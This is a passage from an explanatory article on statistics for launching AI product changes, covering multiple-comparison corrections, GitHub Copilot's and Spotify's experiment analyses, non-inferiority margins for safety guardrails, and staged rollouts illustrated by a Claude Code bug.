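| 1–5 | Two speed metrics, two token counts, share of suggestions from cache | various | below 0.00005 | 0.0042 | 0.0042–0.0063 | 0.0042–0.0208 |
| 6 | Characters kept after 30 seconds | −13.27% | 0.0005 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
| 7 | Characters kept after 5 minutes | −11.56% | 0.0038 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |
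| 8 | Ignored suggestions | +9.31% | 0.0082 | 0.0042 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 |
| 9 | Shown suggestions | +7.73% | 0.0270 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| 10 | Dismissed suggestions | +12.24% | 0.0492 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 |
| 11 | Recurring engagement | +2.04% | 0.3134 | 0.0042 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 |
| 12 | Accepted suggestions | +2.92% | 0.4447 | 0.0042 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| | **Significant results** | | 10 uncorrected | 7 | 8 | 9 |

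The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here 12, and uses the result, 0.0042, as the threshold for every p-value. Seven results pass. However the metrics are correlated, the probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most $12\times0.05/12=0.05$. Confidence intervals are also easy to correct, and with 12 metrics each becomes about 46% wider. The margin on the 9.31% rise in ignored suggestions grows from 6.91 to about 10.1, so its interval now includes zero.

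Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, the third with 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here eight results pass. The last of them is ignored suggestions, where 0.0082 is below 0.05/5, and the method stops at shown suggestions, where 0.0270 is above 0.05/4.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, proved that this limits the family-wise error rate for any combination of real and absent effects. Suppose the change has no effect on $m_0$ of the metrics. Before the first false positive, the procedure has passed at most $12-m_0$ results, all of them real effects, so the threshold at that point is no higher than $0.05/m_0$. Bonferroni's sum then applies to the $m_0$ unaffected metrics alone. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method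 uniformly better than Bonferroni's. This is true for deciding what is significant, but Holm's method doesn't give a useful confidence interval for the metrics that pass, which is why Spotify's platform supports only Bonferroni.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts with the largest p-value instead. It compares that value with $12\times0.05/12$, the next largest with $11\times0.05/12$, and so on until one passes. The first to pass is the result for shown suggestions, because 0.0270 is below 0.0375, so that result and the eight with smaller p-values count as significant. The procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5% if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, allows any correlation by dividing each threshold by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{12}\approx3.1$. Eight results pass under this version.

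Benjamini-Hochberg doesn't limit the probability of at least one false positive. When one metric in the family has a real and obvious effect, it ranks first, and the metric with the next-lowest p-value is tested against a threshold twice as high as Bonferroni's. In Schultzberg's simulations of this situation, at least one false positive occurred 8.8% to 9.6% of the time.

### Several variants with one control

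When a company compares several variants with the same control, the comparisons are correlated. If the control group happens to contain unusually active users, every variant will look worse. Dunnett's test accounts for this correlation, which is 0.5 when the groups are the same size. For three variants, a difference must exceed 2.35 standard errors to be significant, compared with 2.39 under Bonferroni and 1.96 for a single comparison. The test assumes that the averages are approximately normal and that the groups vary by similar amounts. It doesn't compare the variants with one another.

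The Copilot team compared three variants of the editor with a control that had three new features. Each variant removed one of those features. Without the feature that displays a suggestion bit by bit as it arrives, users accepted 10.22% fewer suggestions. That difference is about 3.7 standard errors, which easily passes Dunnett's test. They also ignored 5.57% fewer suggestions, a difference of 2.2 standard errors, which is significant without correction but not under Dunnett's test. The test corrects for the three variants but not for the 12 metrics.

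To detect a one-point rise in resolution for each of three new prompts with Dunnett's test, the support company would need about 30% more users per arm than in a test of a single new prompt. With four arms, the test would need roughly 200,000 users and take 36 days instead of 14.

### How much power a correction costs

At a fixed sample size, a correction makes real effects harder to detect. If the support company treated 12 metrics as equally important and applied Bonferroni with 38,400 users per arm, its chance of detecting a one-point rise in any given metric would fall from 80% to slightly less than 50%. Restoring the 80% chance would take 75% more users. With two metrics, it would take 21% more.

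Arawjo measured how much correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power in offline evaluations, where 3 to 20 versions of a system answer the same test questions and the analyst compares every pair. Power here means the probability that the best version differs significantly from every other version, which is a demanding standard.

| Method | At least one false positive, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores | At least one false positive, pass/fail scores | Power, pass/fail scores |
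|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 39.3% | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 3.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 3.1% | 41.6% | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 4.0% | 41.5% | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3.5% | 45.5% | 2.5% | 26.0% |

Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by ruling out impossible combinations. For example, if version A equals B and B equals C, then A can't differ from C. Romano-Wolf resamples the data to estimate how strongly the comparisons are correlated. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more test questions and Shaffer's method for fewer. Shaffer's method is also safer when any version has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome, which will be common in tests for rare harms.

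Arawjo includes Benjamini-Hochberg for reference but doesn't recommend it, because it doesn't control the family-wise error rate when some effects are real. The table shows it with more power and few false positives, but the false-positive columns come from simulations in which no version differed from any other. In that situation, the false discovery rate, which Benjamini-Hochberg controls, is the same as the family-wise rate. The methods that do control the family-wise rate differ by about two points of power, so the number of tests the company puts in the family matters much more than which of these methods it uses.

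Evidence from live products is harder to interpret. Schultzberg reanalysed 1,296 Spotify experiments under the rule that a change launches if at least one success metric (one whose improvement can justify a launch) improves significantly and no guardrail fails. Without correction, 32.3% of changes would launch, compared with 28.0% under Benjamini-Hochberg, 27.7% under Holm and 23.1% under Bonferroni.

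The 4.5-point gap between Holm and Bonferroni is puzzling because both compare the smallest p-value with the same threshold, so under this rule they should launch almost the same changes. They can differ only when the smallest p-value belongs to a success metric that got worse, which must be too rare to account for the gap. Schultzberg's explanation, that p-values differ between metrics, can't produce it either. The figure for Bonferroni may therefore be too low. None of the figures measures how many of the lost launches were real improvements.

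### GitHub Copilot's 24 candidates

The Copilot team chose target metrics before each experiment based on what the change was supposed to do. In the first phase, for example, it predicted faster suggestions and fewer output tokens. It accepted a candidate only if the intended improvement appeared and no guardrail got significantly worse. It also considered the width of the confidence intervals and the results of internal testing. Each experiment measured 12 metrics on a new random sample of users. The team tested 24 candidates, 14 in the first phase and 10 in the second, and did not adjust for the number of metrics or candidates.

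The version it finally deployed combined the single model with four changes to the editor. Its results against the system then in use were as follows.

| Metric | Change | p-value | Below 0.05 | Below 0.05/12 = 0.0042 | Below 0.05/288 = 0.00017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to display a suggestion | −11.00% | below 0.00005 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to produce a suggestion | −5.18% | below 0.00005 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
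| Output tokens | +20.98% | below 0.00005 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of suggestions from cache | +9.38% | below 0.00005 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recurring engagement | +2.93% | 0.022 | Yes | No | No |
| Dismissed suggestions | −10.06% | 0.045 | Yes | No | No |
| Six other metrics | various | 0.068–0.43 | No | No | No |

The gains in speed and the rise in output tokens, which is a drawback, are both beyond reasonable doubt. The abstract of *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* presents the fall in dismissed suggestions as the main result of the second phase, but that fall is not statistically significant after correction for the 12 metrics. The paper acknowledges this in its introduction and among its limitations.

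Another experiment makes the 10% fall in dismissals more believable. One of the four editor changes stops a suggestion that the user has ignored from reappearing in another form, and the team predicted that this would reduce dismissals. With the model held fixed, dismissals fell by 22.40% (p < 0.00005). The model alone had raised them by about 12%, so combining the two effects gives a fall of roughly 13%, close to the 10% measured. This is only a rough check, because the experiments used different settings and one of them shares its treatment group with the comparison that produced the 10% figure.

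Holm's method and Benjamini-Hochberg both give the same result as Bonferroni on the deployed version, but Benjamini-Hochberg does so only narrowly. Recurring engagement has the fifth-smallest of the 12 p-values, 0.0217, which is just above its threshold of $5\times0.05/12=0.0208$. If the team had recorded one more metric that obviously changed, such as a third measure of speed, recurring engagement would have ranked sixth of 13, with a threshold of 0.0231, and would have counted as significant on the same evidence. A company that uses Benjamini-Hochberg should therefore test metrics that are certain to change separately from those it is unsure about.

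Dividing by 12 corrects for the metrics within one experiment but not for the search over candidates. It leaves each experiment with up to a 5% chance of a false positive. If all 24 candidates were no different from the control, the chance of at least one false positive somewhere in the search would be as high as

$$1-(1-0.05)^{24}\approx0.71$$

The full search produced up to $24\times12=288$ results (the team stopped four experiments early), so a Bonferroni correction for all of them would use the threshold in the last column. Choosing the best-looking candidate also tends to inflate its estimated effect, and correcting the p-value doesn't fix that.

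The team screened many more versions offline, from 208 reinforcement learning runs. Those don't add to the 288, because the offline scores came from different data, so screening on them can't have selected for lucky results among the live users.

The team did correct one analysis, a search for offline scores that predict live results, by applying Benjamini-Hochberg across all the pairs it tested. None of the associations it highlights stayed significant after the correction, including a correlation of −0.71 between one offline benchmark's ratio of acceptances to rejections and dismissals in the first phase. Controlling the false discovery rate was suitable here because the team was looking for ideas rather than deciding on a launch.

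### Which tests form one family

The conclusion about dismissed suggestions depends on whether the family contains one test, 12 or 288, and statistics alone doesn't determine which size is right. A workable rule, though only a suggestion and not established practice, is to put tests in the same family if a false positive in any of them would lead to the same decision or support the same claim.

If any of three new prompts could replace the old one, the three comparisons form a family. If the company would launch a prompt for improving either resolution or customer ratings, the tests of those two metrics also form a family. But if it would launch only when both improve, the two tests need no correction, because a false positive on one metric isn't enough to cause a launch. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) suggests controlling the family-wise error rate when improvement on all metrics is required,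 which would be unnecessarily strict for this decision. Tests by another team on another product belong to a separate family.

Schultzberg similarly argues that an experiment with two success metrics and ten guardrails should divide the 0.05 significance threshold by two, giving 0.025, rather than by 12, which gives about 0.004. Guardrails follow a different rule because they can only block a launch, and including them in the correction can hide regressions. In Copilot's experiment with the model alone, the rises in ignored and dismissed suggestions are no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction, so neither would have counted under a rule against "significant regressions".

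Under the suggested rule, Copilot's launch counts as 24 tests if each candidate had one target metric, because any candidate could have become the product. The significance threshold is then about 0.002. The claim about dismissals needs a larger family of tests, because the team could have announced an improvement in any of several metrics.

A team could avoid the correction by dividing one search into 24 "separate projects", so the plan should define the family of tests before the first one runs. Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg also need the complete list of p-values, but a search has no fixed length, and the company has to decide on the first candidate before it has built the last. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, review methods for tests that arrive one at a time. *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (2017) argues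 that the family-wise rate is usually far too strict for a large and unknown number of tests, and controls the false discovery rate across them instead.

### The case against routine correction

Critics object first that corrections cause false negatives. A false positive may do little harm. If the new prompt has no effect and costs no more to run than the old one, the company loses little by launching it, whereas rejecting a real improvement denies every customer the benefit. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) accepts that false discoveries may do no harm in themselves, and measures the damage by the money a company spends on implementing them. This is a good reason to be more lenient with a change of wording than with a model that uses 21% more output tokens.

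Testing changes without correcting for multiple comparisons can lead teams to launch many that have no effect. In simulations where 80% of the changes had no effect, *Ranking by Lifts* found that up to half of the uncorrected discoveries were false. A rate that high requires low statistical power. If tests detect only 20% of real effects, 1,000 such changes yield 40 true discoveries among the 200 with real effects and, at a 5% threshold, 40 false ones among the other 800.

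The other objection is that families are arbitrary. A result can lose its significance because a colleague added a metric to the dashboard, even though the data behind the result haven't changed. Correcting for each added metric also discourages teams from measuring more, including things that might reveal a harm.

Naming a primary metric in advance mostly answers both objections. The support company can test resolution at the full 5% threshold, with no correction and no loss of power. It can also record 50 other metrics without affecting that test. An unexpected improvement in one of those metrics is an exploratory result and needs its own test.

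A team with several important metrics can also decide before the experiment what order to test them in. It tests the first at 5%, goes on to the second only if the first is significant, and stops at the first failure. The family-wise error rate stays at 5%, because a false positive can occur only if the first metric on the list that the change doesn't affect comes out significant. If the Copilot team had registered the order "time to display, dismissed suggestions, recurring engagement" for its final experiment, all three results would have passed, with p-values of almost zero, 0.045 and 0.022. The team can't claim this now, because it would be choosing the order after seeing the results.

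For user groups, a multilevel model is an alternative to stricter thresholds. It pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls hardest when the estimate is noisy. Take the earlier example of a three-point gain among mobile users from a prompt with no overall effect, and suppose its standard error is one point. If true effects typically differ between groups by half a point, the adjusted estimate is

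$$3\times\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+1^2}=0.6$$

points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 1.5. *Bayesian Sequentially Monitored Multi-arm Experiments with Multiple Comparison Adjustments* (2016) presents the approach as a way to handle many comparisons without the usual loss of power. The result depends on the assumed half-point spread, which is difficult to estimate from a few groups, and the method would also shrink a large effect that was real.

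Choosing a single primary metric doesn't correct for testing many candidates. If the Copilot team had judged all 24 candidates by one metric and none had any effect, they would still have had a 46% chance of seeing at least one false improvement. The simplest remedy is to test the apparent winner again on new users. A candidate with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better in each test, so the chance that any of the 24 passes twice is at most $24\times0.025^2$, or 1.5%.

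## Turning many measures into one launch decision

Corrections for multiple comparisons help the support company judge which of its results are real, but they don't determine whether to launch when the results conflict. A new prompt might solve more problems but slow the chatbot down, and its effect on safety might be uncertain. The company needs a decision rule that covers every combination of results, and it has to design the test around that rule, because the rule determines how often a good prompt fails and a bad one passes.

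### Superiority, non-inferiority and deterioration

Most metrics in a launch decision need one of three tests. The tests differ in their null hypothesis, which is the claim the analyst assumes is true until the data contradict it. Let $\delta$ be the true change in a metric where higher is better, and $M$ the non-inferiority margin.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a significant result shows |
|---|---|---|
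| Superiority | $\delta\le0$ | The variant improves the metric |
| Non-inferiority | $\delta\le-M$ | Any loss is smaller than the margin |
| Deterioration | $\delta\ge0$ | The variant makes the metric worse |

An analyst can read all three results from one 95% confidence interval. The variant is superior if the whole interval lies above zero, non-inferior if it lies above $-M$, and worse if it lies below zero. Each is a one-sided test at 2.5% because it uses only one end of the interval. The signs reverse for metrics where lower is better, such as complaints.

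In a non-inferiority test, the company assumes that the variant is unacceptably worse unless it finds evidence otherwise, whereas in a deterioration test it assumes that the variant does no harm. With very little data, the company is unlikely to reject either assumption, so the variant will usually fail a non-inferiority test but not be flagged by a deterioration test.

### Why "no significant harm" doesn't show safety

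Suppose an LLM judge flags at least one unsafe response for 1% of users under the old prompt, and the company will tolerate a rise of up to 0.2 percentage points. Two tests of different sizes both measure 1.05% under the new prompt.

| Users per arm | Flagged, old prompt | Flagged, new prompt | 95% interval for the rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 21 | −0.57 to 0.67 |
| 80,000 | 800 | 840 | −0.05 to 0.15 |

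Neither rise is significant, but the small test's result is compatible with a rise of 0.67 points, more than three times the margin. Only the large test shows that the rise is acceptable. If the company launched whenever it found no significant harm, a team could get almost any prompt launched by testing it on very few people. General guidance on trial statistics from the FDA, the US drug regulator, calls it "inappropriate" to conclude non-inferiority from a non-significant difference.

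A variant can also be both non-inferior and significantly worse. With 400,000 users per arm and a measured rise of 0.1 points, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.14, so the new prompt almost certainly produces more flagged responses, but the increase is within the margin.

Poor measurement makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Suppose the true share of users who get an unsafe response rises from 1.0% to 1.3%, which is more than the company allows. A judge that catches only half of these cases, with no false flags, would record a rise from 0.5% to 0.65%, which would appear to be within the allowed margin. A fault that gave the old prompt to half of the treatment group would shrink the rise just as much. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European drug regulator, calls the ability to detect a real difference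 "assay sensitivity". A trial without it is more likely to falsely conclude non-inferiority, but no more likely to falsely conclude superiority.

Drug trials can check for this with a placebo arm, since an established drug should beat the placebo. The support company shouldn't use a dangerous prompt on customers for comparison, but it can mix known unsafe responses into the responses the judge reviews and count how many it flags.

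### Spotify's decision rule

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule behind the launch recommendations on Spotify's experimentation platform. It recommends a launch when all four of these conditions hold, and not otherwise:

1. The variant significantly improves one or more success metrics.
2. It passes the non-inferiority test on every guardrail.
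3. It isn't significantly worse on any metric, including those watched only for deterioration.
4. The quality tests find no fault in the experiment, such as a sample ratio mismatch or a difference between the groups before the change reached them.

In their example, a team wants people to play more music. Minutes of music are the success metric, and minutes of podcasts are a guardrail, in case people listen to more music at the expense of podcasts. The share of users whose app crashes is a deterioration metric, which triggers an alarm if it worsens but has no margin. According to Spotify (2020), experimenters assign success and guardrail roles when they create the test and, for each success metric, enter the smallest improvement the test should detect.

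The first two conditions determine how strict each test must be. Let $\alpha$ be the largest acceptable probability of launching a variant that should fail, and $\beta$ the largest acceptable probability of rejecting one that should pass. With $S$ success metrics and $G$ guardrails, the settings are:

| | Significance level | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Each success metric | $\alpha/S$ | $1-\beta/(G+1)$ |
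| Each guardrail | $\alpha$ | $1-\beta/(G+1)$ |

A useless variant can launch if any of the $S$ success metrics gives a false positive. If each false positive has probability $\alpha/S$, the probability that the variant launches is at most $S\times\alpha/S=\alpha$. This is Bonferroni's argument, applied only to the success metrics.

A variant that breaches the margin on complaints can launch only if it passes the complaints test by mistake, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. Adding more guardrails can only make that launch less likely, so guardrails need no correction to their significance level.

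To launch, a good variant must pass all $G$ guardrails and also show an improvement, so it can fail any of $G+1$ tests. If it fails each test with probability $\beta/(G+1)$, the probability that it fails at least one is at most $\beta$. This bound doesn't require the metrics to be independent.

A weakness of the rule is that it allows a launch despite a possible fall in a success metric. Suppose resolution and customer ratings are both success metrics, and a new prompt raises ratings but seems to lower resolution by a non-significant 0.4 points. The prompt can launch, although nobody has shown that the fall is acceptable. Schultzberg and colleagues concede that a stricter rule would require non-inferiority on every success metric, but they chose the weaker condition because the stricter one would make experimenters without statistical training set even more margins. For a test with two or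 three success metrics, the stricter rule seems worth the work of setting the extra margins.

### The cost of requiring every guardrail to pass

Companies commonly plan for 80% power on each metric. With five independent guardrails, a variant that harms nothing then passes all five with probability

$$0.8^5\approx0.33$$

Two out of three harmless variants would fail the test with five guardrails, and only 11% would pass with ten. The team would probably conclude that its ideas were bad, when the actual problem was that the test was too small.

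Schultzberg and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations with five success metrics, five guardrails, two deterioration metrics and two quality tests. The simulated change improved all the success metrics and harmed nothing, so it should have launched at least 80% of the time.

| Method | Launches, independent metrics | Launches, highly correlated metrics |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.5% | 61.8% |
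| Significance corrected for all metrics, power not corrected | 32.3% | 75.6% |
| The rule's own corrections | 85.9% | 95.2% |

When the change had no effect on any metric and the metrics were independent, the uncorrected method falsely launched it only 4.7% of the time, mainly because the method rejected most variants of any kind.

With five guardrails and an overall power target of 80%, each test needs 96.7% power, which takes 83% more users than 80% power does. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) also advises raising the power of each test when a drug must succeed on two measures. Two independent tests with 80% power each have only 64% power together, so it suggests about 90% for each. It urges caution about requiring more than two.

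Relaxing the significance levels would reduce the sample needed, but it would also let through more variants that breach only one guardrail. If a variant breaches two independent guardrails, the chance that it wrongly passes both tests at the 2.5% level is only 0.06%. Relaxing each level to 15.8% would raise that chance to only 2.5%. But a variant that raises complaints unacceptably and leaves everything else unchanged would pass the complaints test 15.8% of the time. The FDA rejects looser levels because they weaken the evidence on each measure.

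### Keeping harm alarms sensitive

Correcting deterioration tests for multiple comparisons makes them less likely to detect real deterioration. Suppose the company watches ten measures, each with a one-sided test at the 5% level, and has an 80% chance of detecting a certain rise in complaints. If it applies a Bonferroni correction across the ten tests, each needs a p-value below 0.5%, and the chance of detecting that rise falls to about 46%. Every further measure included in the correction lowers it again.

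EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) calls adjusting for multiple comparisons "counterproductive" in tests that serve to flag possible risks. *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (Benda, 2017) reports that a redrafted guideline kept that position. The exemption covers only warnings. If a company wants to announce that a new prompt reduces complaints, it is claiming an improvement and should correct for multiple comparisons as it would for any other such claim.

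False alarms matter too. If ten of 100 variants cause one harm each, the uncorrected alarms catch eight of the ten but also stop 36 of the 90 harmless variants, given the 40% false-alarm rate calculated earlier for ten independent checks. The corrected alarms catch four or five and stop about four harmless variants. The correction avoids about 32 false alarms but misses three or four more harms, so it makes sense only if one missed harm is less serious than about nine false alarms. That may be true when the harm is slightly slower replies, but not when it is advice that could injure someone.

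Spotify does correct its alarms, because in its rule any alarm blocks the launch. If $\alpha_-$ is the total probability of a false alarm across all deterioration and quality tests, the other tests need power $1-\beta^*$, where

$$\beta^*=\frac{\beta-\alpha_-}{(1-\alpha_-)(G+1)}$$

The proposition in the paper has $\alpha$ in place of $\alpha_-$, but its proof leads to this version. With $\alpha_-$ at 1% and three guardrails, the required power rises only from 95% to 95.2%. But with ten uncorrected alarms, $\alpha_-$ is about 40%, which exceeds a $\beta$ of 20%, so no sample size can guarantee 80% power.

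An uncorrected alarm should therefore lead to an investigation rather than automatic rejection of the variant. The investigation needs its own decision rule, or it becomes a way to overrule inconvenient results. One option, which is a suggestion and not Spotify's practice, is to retest the variant on new users, with the measure that raised the alarm as a guardrail, and launch only if the variant passes.

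Metrics for harms the company already knows are serious should be guardrails from the start. A deterioration metric blocks a launch only if the data show harm, so a test too small to detect harm lets the variant through. Schultzberg and colleagues find that experimenters hesitate to name some metrics as guardrails because the required sample is too large. If those metrics still influence the decision, leaving them out of the plan hides the risk without reducing it. Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* says that the company rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrail regressions, though it doesn't estimate how many of those regressions are real.

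### A complete test design

The support company now has two new prompts, A and B, to compare with the old one. It would launch either one if it raised the resolution rate from 60% to 61%. The three guardrails are flagged responses, complaints, and slow replies (more than ten seconds' wait for the first answer). The figures are invented.

The company accepts a 2.5% risk of launching a prompt that doesn't help and a 20% risk of missing one that does. Testing two prompts creates two chances of a false improvement, so each resolution test uses a one-sided level of 1.25%. This step extends the rule from Schultzberg and colleagues, which covers one variant and one control. The company divides the 20% risk equally among one success test and three guardrails, which leaves 5% for each, or 95% power.

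The sample-size formula then needs two numbers from the normal distribution, 2.241 for the 1.25% level and 1.645 for 95% power:

$$n=\frac{2\times0.60\times0.40\times(2.241+1.645)^2}{0.01^2}\approx72{,}500$$

The guardrails use the 2.5% level, for which the first number is 1.96, and the margin replaces the one-point target.

| Metric | Current level | Target or margin | Users per arm for 95% power |
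|---|---|---|---|
| Users whose first problem the chatbot solves | 60% | 1 point better | 72,500 |
| Users with a flagged response | 1% | 0.2 points worse | 64,300 |
| Users who complain | 2% | 0.3 points worse | 56,600 |
| Users who wait over ten seconds | 5% | 0.5 points worse | 49,400 |

The largest requirement determines the size of the test, which is 72,500 users per arm and 217,500 in all. That is about 40 days of traffic, compared with 14 for the original two-prompt test. At this size the guardrails have more power than they need, so a prompt that adds one point and harms nothing would pass all four tests at least 89% of the time.

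The company also has to decide whether 2.5% is strict enough for the guardrails. If both prompts are unsafe, the risk that at least one passes could approach 5%. Testing flagged responses at 1.25% as well would keep that risk to at most 2.5%, and would require 74,800 users per arm. The added protection is worth a 3% larger test, but the examples below keep to 72,500.

This power calculation assumes that a good prompt does not change the guardrail metrics. A prompt that truly raises flagged responses by 0.1 points, half the margin, would pass that guardrail slightly less than half the time.

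The rest of the plan follows from the decision rule:

- A prompt qualifies if the whole 97.5% interval for its gain in resolution is above zero and the upper end of the 95% interval for each guardrail is below the margin. (The wider interval for resolution matches the 1.25% level.)
- The user counts must pass the mismatch check.
- Ten other measures, such as crashes and repeated questions, have uncorrected 5% alarms that trigger a retest. With two prompts there are 20 alarms, so the company should expect about one false alarm per test.
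- Every version must meet the 1% safety floor for messages about a gas smell. All three passed offline. Reviewers also read the first 1,000 such messages in each arm of the live test, and a version passes with up to four unsafe answers.
- If both prompts qualify, the company launches the one that solves more problems, or the cheaper one if they are close.

### Three possible results

Here are three results that prompt A might produce. Complaints and slow replies stay within their margins, and no other alarm goes off.

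| Result | Gain in resolution, in points (97.5% interval) | Rise in flagged users, in points (95% interval) | Unsafe answers to 1,000 gas messages | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 1.2 (0.6 to 1.8) | 0.02 (−0.08 to 0.12) | 2 | Launch |
| Safety inconclusive | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.23) | 3 | Don't launch yet |
| Floor breached | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.6) | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.13) | 22 | Reject and withdraw |

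In the clear pass, the gain might be as small as 0.6 points, less than the one-point target. The prompt still passes because the rule requires only evidence of an improvement, and the target was used only to set the sample size. If the company wouldn't launch a prompt for a gain of 0.6 points, it should have required the interval to lie above a higher number.

The inconclusive case will cause the most argument. The prompt solves 15 more problems per 1,000 users, and the judge flags only about one more user per 1,000. But the interval includes the 0.2-point margin, so the true rise may be negligible or more than the company agreed to accept. Under the rule, the company rejects the prompt for now because its supporters had to show that it was safe enough and haven't done so.

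The judge flagged 812 users with the new prompt and 725 with the old one. If the plan provides for human review, reviewers can read all the flagged conversations without knowing which prompt produced them. They may find that the new prompt discusses gas leaks more openly and that the extra flags are false. If the true rise is 0.1 points, another test would need about 163,000 users per arm to have 80% power to show that the rise is below 0.2 points. Rewriting the prompt is probably a better use of the time.

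In the last case, the prompt produces the largest gain and passes every guardrail. The 22 unsafe answers add at most 0.03 points to the flagged rate because they affect so few of the 72,500 users. But among customers who smell gas, the rate of unsafe answers is 2.2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 3.3%, clearly over the 1% floor. The company withdraws the prompt regardless of the results in the other columns. It should also find out why the offline test did not detect the problem, since prompt B passed the same test.

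### Who sets the margin, and on what grounds

In this design, the 0.2-point margin for flagged responses affects the verdict more than any formula does. With a margin of 0.25, the inconclusive prompt would launch. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters choose their own margins and often find this difficult. They run a deterioration test on every guardrail, partly because a harmful variant that passes an overly generous margin may still fail that test.

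Managers can judge the margin more easily when it is expressed as a number of people. With 5,500 users a day, 0.2 points means 11 more people a day with a flagged response, or about 4,000 a year. The target of one point means 55 more problems solved a day, or about 20,000 a year. A manager who would approve "0.2 points" without much thought may hesitate over 4,000 people, and can ask how serious the flagged responses usually are.

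Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades, and EMA's draft contains several rules that carry over:

- The margin for a safety risk should be the increase in risk that is acceptable in itself, and experts and patients' representatives can help to decide what that is.
- The trial's plan should fix the margin in advance. If somebody changes it later, it is hard to show that the results didn't influence the change.
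- A sponsor shouldn't choose a margin because a trial of feasible size can meet it. If the trial can't rule out an important difference, the sponsor should admit that.
- Hoped-for advantages elsewhere don't justify a wider margin at the planning stage.

Companies will be most tempted to break the rule about feasible size. Halving the margin for flagged responses to 0.1 points would quadruple the sample to about 257,000 users per arm, or 140 days of traffic for three arms. If 0.1 points is the largest increase the company can accept, passing a 40-day test with a 0.2-point margin doesn't show that the change is acceptable. The company would have to look for the harm in an enriched test set and state that the live test can't rule it out.

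The rule about hoped-for advantages prevents the company from counting a benefit before it has evidence. After a trial, the EMA weighs demonstrated benefits against a modest loss of effectiveness, and meeting the margin doesn't guarantee approval. The support company could likewise accept slightly slower replies in exchange for a proven gain in resolution, if its decision rule allowed for this beforehand.

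Changes that save money need a different kind of margin. Suppose the company wants a cheaper model that solves nearly as many problems. Resolution becomes a guardrail, and if no success metric remains, each guardrail needs power $1-\beta/G$. Drug trials often derive such a margin from the benefit the existing treatment has already shown. If an earlier test found that the current model solves 2 to 4 points more problems than its predecessor, a 2-point margin could give up all of that gain. A 1-point margin would preserve at least 1 of the 2 points the company can be confident of.

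That calculation assumes that the current model's advantage is still as large as when the company measured it, which may not be true if the customers or the help articles have changed. A large past gain also doesn't make a large loss acceptable. If the current model had solved 10 points more than its predecessor, a 5-point margin would preserve half of that gain but allow 275 more customers a day to go without an answer.

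The team that wrote the new prompt shouldn't set the margins for serious harms, because it wants the prompt to launch and knows how much traffic it has. A sensible arrangement might be for the people responsible for safety to set one margin for each serious harm and use it in every test, while product teams set the margins for measures such as speed. Drug companies have to defend their margins to a regulator. An AI company usually has no outside reviewer before a launch, so publishing the margins would at least allow others to object.

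An AI company can also withdraw a prompt within hours, which is a reason to accept wider margins for harms that end when the prompt is withdrawn, such as slow replies to customers. This reason doesn't apply to harms that can outlast the prompt, such as an injury to someone who followed bad advice about a gas leak.

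## Raising traffic in stages and checking results early

The support company's plan needs 72,500 customers on each prompt, but the company doesn't have to expose them all at once. It can give a new prompt to a few customers, check for serious faults, and then raise the share in steps. This staged rollout, or ramp-up, limits the damage a bad prompt can do. It also makes the results harder to analyse, because the share of customers on each prompt changes during the test and people see results before it ends.

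### What each stage is for

| Stage | Who gets the new version | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Employees | Whether there are obvious faults |
| Shadow test | Nobody | Speed, cost and crashes on real messages |
| Canary | About 1% of users | Whether real use provokes gross faults |
| Equal split | Half of the users in the test | How large the effect is, and whether the guardrails hold |
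| Full release with a holdback | All but about 5% of users | Whether the effect lasts |

Staff can describe a fault precisely, but they aren't typical users and often don't run the same software. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the program keep clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, partly because the bug affected only idle sessions and partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The company now promises that more staff will use the exact public build, and that changes that might make the tool less intelligent will get soak periods and gradual rollouts.

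A canary could have missed this bug too, if the company looked only at averages. Suppose 5% of sessions go idle and the bug lowers their success rate from 60% to 40% (these figures are invented). The overall rate falls by one point, which takes 38,400 sessions per arm to detect. Comparing only the idle sessions takes 96 per arm, which requires a total of about 1,900 sessions per arm. This works if the company identifies idle sessions the same way in both arms, before the change can affect them.

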